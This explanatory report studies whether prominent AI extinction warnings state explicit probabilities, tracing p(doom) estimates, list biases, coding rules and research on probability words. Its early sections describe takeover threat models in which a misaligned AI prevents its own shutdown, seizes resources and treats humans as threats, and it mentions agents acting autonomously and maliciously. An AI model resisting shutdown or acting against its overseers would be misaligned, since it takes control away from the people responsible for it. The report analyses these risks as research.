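# How often prominent AI extinction warnings state explicit probabilities

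## What AI extinction warnings are and how a probability can be stated

An AI extinction warning is a published statement that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Only some warnings include a probability. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability.

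### Why AI might be that dangerous

Most of the warnings concern AI that does not exist yet, usually superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. The September 2026 Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts the fears into two routes. People could use very capable AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen or to knock out infrastructure on an unprecedented scale, or they could lose control of the AI.

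People could lose control of an AI system because the goals it ends up with after training may differ from the ones its developers intended. With a weak system, this is a nuisance, and someone switches it off. But a system that plans well enough can work out that it will not reach its goal while switched off. That gives it a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and if it is much smarter than its operators, it may succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early illustration in *Existential Risks* (2002). People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and, without any malice, it kills the person who asked by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device. If AI also helps to build better AI, people may have very little time to notice a problem.

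Like extinction, disempowerment can be permanent. Humans survive but have little or no say over the future.

According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause such a loss of control, though Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The warnings are therefore forecasts of something with no precedent, which makes it unclear what a probability would mean.

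### What the number is a probability of

Some probabilities come from counting. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how John Graunt, a London merchant, went through parish death records in 1662 and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction this way, because it has never happened.

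A probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, a person's degree of belief that the catastrophe will happen. Bostrom called this the "best current subjective estimate". A credence can be reasonable even if the event turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time because the people involved had to act on what they knew.

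The usual way to measure a credence is to ask what odds the person would bet at. This fails for human extinction because, as Bostrom noted, only a fool would bet on it with no chance of getting paid. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a substitute that is a bit silly but works. A genie offers to settle the fate of the world by spinning a wheel that dooms it with probability p. Your credence is the value of p above which you would refuse the spin and let history take its course.

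That leaves three things a speaker has to fix before the number means anything to someone else.

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The idea comes from Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post from around 2010, illustrates the difference with an eternal dystopia in which plenty of people are alive. Anyone's probability of existential catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and it can be much higher.

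Warnings also differ in their time horizon, the date by which or period within which the catastrophe would happen. A 10% chance by 2036 is a very different warning from a 10% chance at any time in the future.

Finally, a stated probability may be conditional, meaning it is the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if that happens. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. They could honestly report either 20% or 10%, depending on whether they assume superintelligence is built.

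Two people can give the same overall probability of catastrophe from superintelligence but disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of going catastrophically wrong if it does. Another is certain it will arrive and gives a 10% chance that it goes catastrophically wrong. Both would state an overall probability of 10%. If superintelligence arrives next year, the first person should raise their estimate to 20%, while the second should stay at 10%.

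### Numbers before 2014

People were estimating the probability of the end of the world well before the current wave of AI warnings. The three best-known estimates cover every cause of disaster, including AI.

In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) first put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which Leslie called a "guesstimate", and then raised it to 40%. The increase came from the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised, and not from any new danger. If humanity dies out soon, roughly one in ten of all the humans who ever live are alive now. If humanity lasts for ages or fills the galaxy, the share is perhaps one in 10,000, or less than one in ten million. Being alive now is much less surprising if the end is near, so by Bayesian reasoning one should raise one's credence that it is.

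Raising the probability of doom soon from 5% to 40% means treating the evidence as about 13 times more likely if doom comes soon than if it doesn't. Leslie's comparison of one in ten with one in 10,000 is a factor of 1,000, which would raise 5% to 98%. Leslie did not show the calculation behind the 40% figure.

Leslie's book of the same year has yet another figure. The engineer Ronald Bracewell, reviewing it in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), quotes Leslie as inclined to put the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That makes the risk 30% or more, which is compatible with 40% but is not the same claim. Bracewell was annoyed that Leslie, after so much talk of risk assessment, declined to combine the separate risks by standard actuarial methods. The book lists more than twenty dangers, including nuclear war, an unwillingness to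 rear children, and "disasters connected with computers".

Bostrom's figure in the 2002 paper is a lower bound. Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure has no date attached and covers every existential disaster in the paper, including slow and non-lethal ones. Badly programmed superintelligence ranks fourth on a rough ranking of sudden extinction scenarios, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of the computer simulation we may be living in, but Bostrom gave it no probability of its own. The 25% is close to Leslie's figure but doesn't rest on Leslie's reasoning, since Bostrom thought it a mistake to apply the doomsday argument to our actual situation.

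The best-remembered estimate comes from Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, but people usually misremember it as a probability of human extinction. Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century* gives odds "no better than 50-50" that our present civilization survives to the end of the century, a claim that *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) quotes and doubts. A civilization can collapse and leave survivors, but the book's subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and later retellings kept the 50% figure while applying it to humanity. About a decade later, a Gizmodo reporter asked Rees whether the "odds for humanity's survival" had changed. Rees said they were about the same, then described something that would "significantly set back civilization". During the coronavirus pandemic, The National introduced Rees as having predicted a 50% chance of "humanity's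 demise".

Michael Aird (2020) tried to put the three estimates on one scale in a database of existential risk estimates. Spread evenly, Leslie's 30% over 500 years comes to just under 7% per century, and Rees's 50% over 97 years comes to about 51%. The spreadsheet returns an error for Bostrom's estimate because the number of years is entered as a question mark.

Before 2014, people gave probabilities of extinction from AI alone mostly when asked. Aird lists a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk whose median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI, compared with 19% from all causes. Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel asked 37 experts about AI, and most of those who answered seem to have found extinction from human-level AI implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

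Warnings without numbers are just as old. Bostrom's *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006) lists Leslie, Rees and the 25% floor alongside the American judge Richard Posner, who gave no estimate and concluded only that the risk is "greater than is commonly supposed". Bostrom also cautioned that those who believe the risk is larger may be more likely to write books about it, a caution that applies to any tally of published warnings.

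### Where "p(doom)" came from

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, who asked why it had been so consistently overestimated. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(x) is the probability of x, and Tyler used "doom" to mean any catastrophe, not only one caused by AI. He suspected that attention-seeking was partly responsible for the overestimates and gave Rees's one-in-two estimate as an example.

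For years, P(doom) was an inside joke among rationalists, the community around LessWrong. The term spread to newspapers and podcasts in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about where the technology was heading. By then "doom" usually meant doom by AI, and P(doom) became the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster. This definition is imprecise because people can disagree about which disasters are comparable to extinction.

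Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), listed some of the things people used the term to mean: the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds human-level AI, that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, and "like 10 other things". A commenter gave an example of the confusion this can cause. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but acceptable for the sake of progress, and he uses "doom" only for everyone dying, so he says 5%. Alice concludes that Bob considers disempowerment unlikely, when he considers it more likely than she does. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, proposed giving two numbers, one for the probability that anyone builds human-level AI and one for the probability of doom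 if they do. This would clarify the conditions, but the event and the date would still be vague.

Journalists have not settled on a meaning for p(doom) either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defines it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Fifteen months later, an Axios explainer widened it to any "existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario" from AI, adding that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

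Similar probabilities can cover very different time spans. The podcaster Lex Fridman put his p(doom) at about 10% in June 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. King understood Fridman to use p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us. If Fridman still meant that in 2025, Hubinger's claim is much more alarming, and a list of p(doom) figures that gave only the percentages would hide the difference.

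### Why it matters whether there is a number

With all these defects, why care whether a warning has a number in it?

Without a stated probability, it is hard to tell whether two people disagree about the risk of extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows the results of an expert survey on the chance of extinction within five years. The answers range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, yet all the respondents could truthfully say that extinction is possible.

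Stating a probability also lets readers see when someone's estimate changes. Leslie's went from 5% to 40%, and a reader can ask whether the argument justified a jump of that size. Someone who says in both 2015 and 2026 that AI could end humanity, without giving a number, may have completely changed their mind about how likely that is without readers being able to tell.

The error in a numerical forecast can be measured. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2036, a 10% forecast of extinction by then scores 0.01 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81. "It could happen" can't be scored because it fits either outcome. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that a forecaster who always answers zero will have the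 best score whenever anyone is alive to check it. In practice, scoring has to rely on intermediate steps, such as when AI reaches a given ability, which helps only if the forecaster has stated those steps.

Both kinds of warning still appear. In the week of Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, warned about building superintelligence without better methods for keeping it to human intentions. "I expect we will permanently lose control of it," he wrote, adding that most people could die if that happened. His conditional warning gave no figure, though he had published a detailed set of figures in 2023. One person's change of style is little evidence about the field as a whole. Finding out whether the field has moved toward or away from numbers since 2014 requires counting, and the results may well differ between books, research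 papers, joint statements and individuals speaking for themselves.

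## How to choose the warnings and record whether each gives a probability

Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values can't be used to measure how often warnings include estimates, because people get into the table by giving one. Starting from an existing list would otherwise be the quickest way to count the warnings, and this table is the best-known, with 39 entries in early December 2026.

### Why existing lists can't answer the question

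In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that, by Axios' count, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and added his estimate of over 10% within a decade. Wikipedia's table includes Hubinger but not Coxon or Stephen Hawking. Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind came years before ChatGPT and still appears in news stories, including Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...* (2026).

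Growth in such a list also doesn't show whether the share of warnings with a number is rising. Suppose 100 people each issue one warning in the first year and 20 give a number, then 200 people each issue one in the second year and 30 give a number. The list gains more names in the second year, but the share of warnings with a number falls from 20% to 15%.

The table's dates are not reliable evidence of a trend, because each person has only one row, and its date may be that of the original statement, of a news article that repeated it, or of the day an editor looked up the page. Nine rows have no date. Of the other 30, one is from 2022, six are from 2023, seven from 2024, eleven from 2025 and five from 2026, so a plot would appear to show probability estimates becoming much more common after 2022.

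The row for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "c. 5–50%" and the date May 23, 2025. The figure comes from a 2011 email interview in Alexander Kruel's series, and the date is when an editor retrieved it. The row also omits most of Legg's answer. Kruel asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg said it depended on the definitions, took the question to mean extinction within something like a year of human-level AI, and answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." The interview doesn't belong in the count because it predates 2014.

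The row for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has the same mistake, but its date is off by only two days. The date listed for the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate comes from a 2023 news article, but Ord had published the estimate in a book three years earlier.

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gives a year for two of its survey averages but for none of the individuals' estimates. It cautions that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, as does Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on extinction risk. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the race to build more powerful AI, and its list ends with an invitation to join. For scale, the list also includes Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping. A note beside the entry for PauseAI's founder,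 Joep Meindertsma, explains that the remaining 60% is largely "we can pause", so his estimate is partly a forecast of the campaign's own success.

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists eight estimates, all but one of them at or below 50%. He admits that this is misleading, because he had trouble thinking of other worried people who were "famous enough that you would have heard of them" and had also given a specific number in public.

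Academic reviews also include only claims that give a number. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, all of them quantified. This suited its purpose of comparing estimation methods, but it leaves out everyone who warned without giving a number.

The right method is content analysis, in which researchers sort a set of texts by fixed rules and count the results. Researchers have used it on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to count how often each degree of certainty appears. Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of AI extinction warnings. The closest study is probably Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), but it is a survey of experts' beliefs, not of published warnings. There is therefore no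 earlier count against which to check the tally in the later sections.

### Step 1: Decide which warnings count

A warning goes into the count if it meets three conditions:

1. Its author or publisher released it in 2014 or later.
2. It includes a claim that AI could cause human extinction or permanent human disempowerment.
3. It is prominent, meaning that at least two large news organisations covered it, or other researchers have cited it heavily, or its signatories include heads of major AI laboratories or leading scientists.

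None of the conditions mentions a number. That is the whole point of having them.

The second condition excludes some of the people on the p(doom) lists. Wikipedia's table gives a p(doom) of 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen and "c. 0%" for the software engineer Grady Booch. These are opinions about AI risk but not warnings. The condition also excludes predictions of mass unemployment and of AI disasters from which humanity would recover.

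Prominence is harder to define. Hubinger's post clearly qualifies because Axios covered it, as did Fox Business in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). For research papers, "heavily cited" has no natural cutoff. Whoever does the counting should choose one before checking which papers give probabilities, because otherwise it is very easy to find a reason to include the papers that fit a theory.

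News coverage may also favour numbers. The Fox Business headline consists mostly of Hubinger's figure, and Axios reported that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. That may have been because of the number, or because a senior safety researcher at Anthropic was agreeing with someone who had just quit in protest. Refusing to give a number can also make a headline, as Royle's article shows. But if editors prefer figures, the news test will result in too many numerical warnings by individuals. This matters less for papers and joint statements, which can qualify through citations and signatures.

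### Step 2: Decide what counts as one warning

Each document counts once, no matter how many people wrote or signed it. A person who gives warnings in interviews, posts or testimony counts once per period, even if they repeat themselves.

The choice of unit can change the answer greatly. Suppose a sample contains one open letter with 300 signatories and no probability, plus ten individual warnings, six of which give one. If each document or individual speaker counts as one warning, 6 of the 11 warnings (55%) state a probability. If every signature counts as a separate warning, the share falls to 6 of 310, or about 2%. Both figures are correct, but the second mostly reflects how many signatures the organisers collected.

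When someone issues several warnings in the same period, the one with the highest likelihood code represents them all. This biases the count toward numbers, because someone who gives many interviews has more chances to state one. Using a typical statement instead would require deciding what is typical of someone who sometimes gives a figure and sometimes says only that "it could end badly." A person who warns in two periods counts in both, so that changes between periods are recorded. For example, Paul Christiano gave detailed figures in 2023 but none in the warning of September 2026.

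*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) now contains a note from May 2022 that raises the overall probability from about 5% to more than 10%. It still counts as one document from 2021, with the revision recorded next to it.

### Step 3: Give each warning a likelihood code

The code runs from 0 to 4 and records the form in which a warning states how likely the catastrophe is.

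| Code | What the warning contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No likelihood | The one-sentence statement of 2023 |
| 1 | Words only | Christiano in 2026: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" |
| 2 | A comparison, or a bare bound without a percentage | The risk is "not zero" |
| 3 | A point, range or bound in figures | Hubinger: over 10% within a decade |
| 4 | A figure worked out from stated premises | Carlsmith: about 5% by 2070, from six probabilities multiplied together |

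A warning coded 3 or 4 states an explicit probability. The code doesn't measure how worried the speaker is, since someone can get a 1 for writing that extinction is nearly certain and a 3 for writing that it has a 2% chance.

It also doesn't measure how much thought went into the number, so a wild guess of 15% still gets a 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who has given figures himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

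Most warnings are easy to code. The ones below are not, and several of them have misled the people who compile lists.

Wikipedia's table lists the p(doom) of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as ">0%". *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases the answer he gave on a different podcast, Hard Fork, when its hosts asked him for a number. According to the paraphrase, he said that nobody knows, since experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, and that it is "nonsense to put a probability on it", but that the risk is non-zero and deserves careful research. Lila Ibrahim, Hassabis's colleague and a signatory of the 2023 statement, gave Royle almost the same answer in August 2026: "It's not zero. Anything beyond that is just me guessing". Wikipedia's table doesn't include Ibrahim.

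A probability described only as "non-zero" or "greater than zero" gets a 2, even though "greater than zero" is strictly a bound in figures, which would make it a 3. The bound excludes only zero, and anyone who says that AI could cause extinction has already excluded that. Recording it as ">0%" would make it look as though the speaker had estimated the probability rather than refused to.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also has ">0%" in the table, with a footnote that quotes the words "Big enough to take seriously." Those words alone would score a 1, or a 2 with "non-zero" added, but neither version gives an explicit probability.

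Journalists sometimes do the opposite and replace a number with a vaguer phrase. The day after Hubinger's post, Axios wrote that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, although Hubinger had said over 10%. A coder who relied on the Axios sentence would record a 2 instead of a 3, so coders must use the speaker's own words wherever possible.

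**Comparisons of danger.** A comparison gets a 2 only if it compares likelihoods. Coxon's sentence "No other human activity poses this level of danger" gets a 0 on its own, because danger depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be. Human extinction is so bad that it could rank as the greatest danger even at a very low probability. The 2023 statement also gets a 0, because it compares risks only as priorities and doesn't indicate how likely any of them is.

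LeCun, an AI pioneer and well-known sceptic about its dangers, said that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Step 1 excludes the remark because it isn't a warning, but it is a good test of the code. It compares likelihoods without giving a percentage, so its code would be 2.

Other people have turned LeCun's asteroid comparison into a number. PauseAI's list keeps the asteroid in a note, while Wikipedia's table has "<0.01%". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that cites PauseAI's list, also puts LeCun at "< 0.01%", next to a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". Field describes LeCun's probability as "effectively zero". None of these follows from the remark, because a percentage would require the probability of an asteroid impact over a specific period, and LeCun didn't give a period. A deadly impact is extremely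 unlikely this century but much more likely over the next hundred million years.

By September 2026, according to Axios, LeCun was calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and saying that any estimate was a wild guess. By most accounts, nuclear war is a far bigger risk than asteroids. Someone who converted this remark and his earlier comparison with asteroids into percentages could easily conclude that he had become more worried, when he had only changed the disaster he used for comparison.

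Wikipedia's table lists a p(doom) of "10-90%" for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The source is a 2022 essay in which Karnofsky imagines that someone develops transformative AI very soon, an exercise he calls a nearcast. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario "under 10% or over 90%".

So the range describes which confident opinions Karnofsky rejects. To treat it as his own credence, a coder has to infer that he doesn't hold one of those opinions himself. That inference seems just safe enough to give the statement a 3. The range is also for the probability of takeover, conditional on the nearcast, so it shouldn't be listed in the same column as unconditional probabilities of extinction. Alexander's list has Karnofsky at 50%, "on a somewhat related question". When a case is this close, it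 makes sense to run the count both ways and see whether the result changes.

A warning that gives only a floor, such as "over 10%", counts as a 3, but it is compatible with both 11% and 95%. Five rows in Wikipedia's table give only a floor above zero, from Hubinger's 10% to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, worried that people in that community kept publishing numbers lower than they believed, citing a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%". Averaging floors as if they were point estimates would understate how worried the speakers are, so the record should keep the "over".

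In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio gave a figure of about 20% and cited several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying these two gives more than 25%. Bengio may well have had other reasons for a lower figure, but this one gets a 3 because a 4 requires that a reader can reconstruct the figure from what the author wrote.

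### What readers make of probability words

This method does not translate the words of a code 1 warning, such as "likely", into numbers. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have both tried this with their own warnings, and the results were bad enough to caution against doing it for AI.

Sherman Kent, who worked on the US government's National Intelligence Estimates at the CIA, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a March 1951 estimate concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had understood the odds to be much lower and was taken aback.

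Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest scattered in between. They had all worked on the text and agreed on its wording without agreeing on the probability it expressed.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by drawing up a table. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30%, and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5. Analysts were to use "possible" only when something important was neither certain nor impossible and they couldn't put odds on it, and they were never to strengthen it with words like "serious" or "distinct". Kent noted with approval that statisticians sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability". Hassabis and Ibrahim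 meant something very close to this by their answers.

Few of Kent's colleagues adopted the table, and warnings about AI often break its rules. For example, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the outcome "could easily" be extinction. Kent hoped people would use "we expect" as a synonym for "probable", in which case Christiano's "I expect" would mean about 75%.

Kent's words also work badly for a risk that is improbable but terrible. His band for "almost certainly not" includes 11%, but someone who believes that AI has an 11% chance of killing everyone is not going to write that it almost certainly won't. Kent himself wrote that calling an important 30% chance "improbable" would probably "convey a much more negative attitude than you intend". This may be part of the reason warnings so often use words such as "serious" and "significant", which express concern without specifying a probability.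 Carlsmith gave "significant risk" as an example of the purely qualitative language that his report's probabilities were meant to improve on.

A companion survey at the CIA, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its close equivalents and a lot of disagreement about other expressions.

The best experimental evidence on how readers interpret probability words comes from studies of climate reports. The IPCC has an official scale on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, some with the probability word changed to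 balance the set. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give the probability they thought the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

Budescu and colleagues divided the readers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences. The second could also open the official scale by clicking a button. The third saw the official range printed beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and the fourth saw a narrower range beside each word.

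A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among readers who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum of 10%. Making the scale available one click away helped only a little. Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more. The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which was still above the maximum printed in the text.

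The volunteers all came from one university, but the result has held up in broader samples. *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) describes a 2012 repeat with a nationally representative sample of Americans. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the authors intended.

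Better definitions of probability words would help, but not enough. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that organisations' official lists of these words vary greatly and that few have been tested empirically. They based their own definitions on how Americans use the words and tested them on British and Australian readers. Budescu reports that about 40% of the readers' interpretations matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, so most interpretations still didn't match.

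Code 1 therefore has to stay a separate category for AI warnings. Two people who both call extinction from AI a "serious possibility" may have credences of 20% and 80%, as Kent's colleagues did. Someone who moves from "possible" to "likely" over ten years may have raised their estimate or only changed their wording. Assigning a percentage to such statements would attribute to the speaker an estimate they never made.

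The size of the distortion could be different for AI, but that wouldn't make it any safer to translate the words into probabilities. The climate experiments used fairly technical sentences with an official scale behind them, while a warning about AI usually has no scale. Earlier research cited by Budescu and colleagues also found that people read the same word differently depending on how severe the event is, and extinction is among the most severe.

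### Step 4: Record whose figure it is and what it covers

Explicit probabilities need some further notes, because a bare 3 can hide very different things.

The first note records whether the figure is borrowed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists a 50% probability for Hinton and over 95% for Yudkowsky, both taken from Wikipedia's table. These figures show what Hinton and Yudkowsky reportedly think, but not the credence of the person quoting them. Borrowed figures can also go out of date or lose their context. In December 2026, the same table had Hinton at 10–20% "all-things-considered", with over 50% as an "independent impression". A warning whose only figure is borrowed keeps its 3 but is flagged, so that the count can be done with and without such cases.

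The next thing to record is whether somebody asked for the probability. Hubinger volunteered a number in a post, while Legg gave one in answer to Kruel's questionnaire. If interviewers started asking everyone for their p(doom) after the term became popular in 2023, the number of published figures would go up even if nobody had become more inclined to offer one. Refusals are also worth recording. Hassabis declined to give a percentage when the hosts of Hard Fork asked, which is better evidence of unwillingness than silence from a person nobody has asked.

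The last item to record is completeness, meaning whether the speaker has stated the event, the time horizon and the conditions. The event causes the most trouble. In spring 2023, two quite different estimates from Christiano were in circulation. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported his probability of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Wikipedia's table has 50%, which is his probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. Both are accurate, but a list with one number per person has to omit one of them. Sometimes the event is unclear even in the original, as with Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which Royle told readers referred to "our existence".

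A vague description of an event may also affect how people interpret its probability. In the 2009 experiment, readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a sea level rise of up to four metres. Budescu and colleagues suspected that the vaguer description caused the difference, although the two events also differ in other ways.

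Warnings most often omit the time horizon. Only four of the 39 rows in Wikipedia's table give one, even counting the footnotes. People rarely say that a probability is unconditional, so the practical rule is to treat a figure with a fixed date and no "if" as unconditional. Hubinger's post, which TechSpot quotes, is complete under this rule because it gives a probability that AI kills all humans in the next decade, with no "if". A figure that depends on someone building superintelligence can also be complete if the speaker states that condition and gives a period, such as ten years after superintelligence arrives.

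One of the most carefully specified figures in the table comes from the software engineer known as 15, who founded the website 15.ai. It gives the event (human extinction due to AI) and the date (2100), and it allows for people intervening along the way. The probability is under 1%, so it doesn't count as a warning.

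## Books from Superintelligence to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Of six well-known books that have warned about AI since 2014, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* appears to be the only one that gives a percentage for the danger. A one-sentence statement may be too short to include a probability and its conditions, but lack of space can't explain why a 300-page book omits them.

Books also need a rule for the word "could", which appears on nearly every page. Every warning contains a "could" somewhere, so a bare "could", "may" or "perhaps" adds nothing and gets a 0. A score of 1 requires words that express some degree of likelihood, such as "likely" or "could easily".

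### Superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives its warning in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. Its goals need not be ones that people would consider wise, because almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi is a lot easier to build than one designed to promote human welfare. Almost any goal would also give the machine reasons to gather resources and remove threats. Humans may be threats, and they are certainly made of atoms the machine could use. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

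That sentence gets a 1. Each part of the argument has its own qualifier: the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reasons to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom would have had to put a figure on each part to get a 4. The wording allows readers to take the three qualifiers as 30%, 60% and 80%, which multiply to about 14%, or as 80%, 90% and 95%, which multiply to about 68%.

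In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists eight of his qualifiers, from "possibly" and "might" to "very likely" and "almost certainly", and says he placed each one "carefully and deliberately". He presumably had some idea of how "could well" differed from "probably", but he doesn't define them, so readers have to guess. He also says that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones.

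By "default", Bostrom also means what happens "absent a special effort" to give the machine better goals, so someone can believe that doom is the default and still expect humanity to avoid it. Much of the rest of the book is about what that effort might involve.

Readers have tended to strengthen Bostrom's claim. He called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" and put a question mark in both the chapter title and the section heading. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a sympathetic review by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, summarizes his case as being that the default outcome "is likely to be catastrophic". Ten years after the book came out, the magazine Quillette (2024) put it as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom." A coder who relied on these summaries would have recorded a stronger claim than Bostrom made.

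The book's percentages for catastrophe come from a survey of AI experts that Bostrom helped run. An endnote gives the average probability that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, as 17.2% for all respondents and 7.6% for the most-cited researchers. Under the rule for borrowed figures, *Superintelligence* gets a 3 with a flag, and a 1 when the count excludes such figures.

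Bostrom then says he differs from the survey in thinking "an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome" somewhat more likely than a balanced one. His statement stays at 1 instead of earning the 2 for a comparison of likelihoods, because it combines the two extremes and so doesn't narrow down the probability of catastrophe. Someone could agree with it whether they gave utopia a 60% probability and doom 1%, or the reverse.

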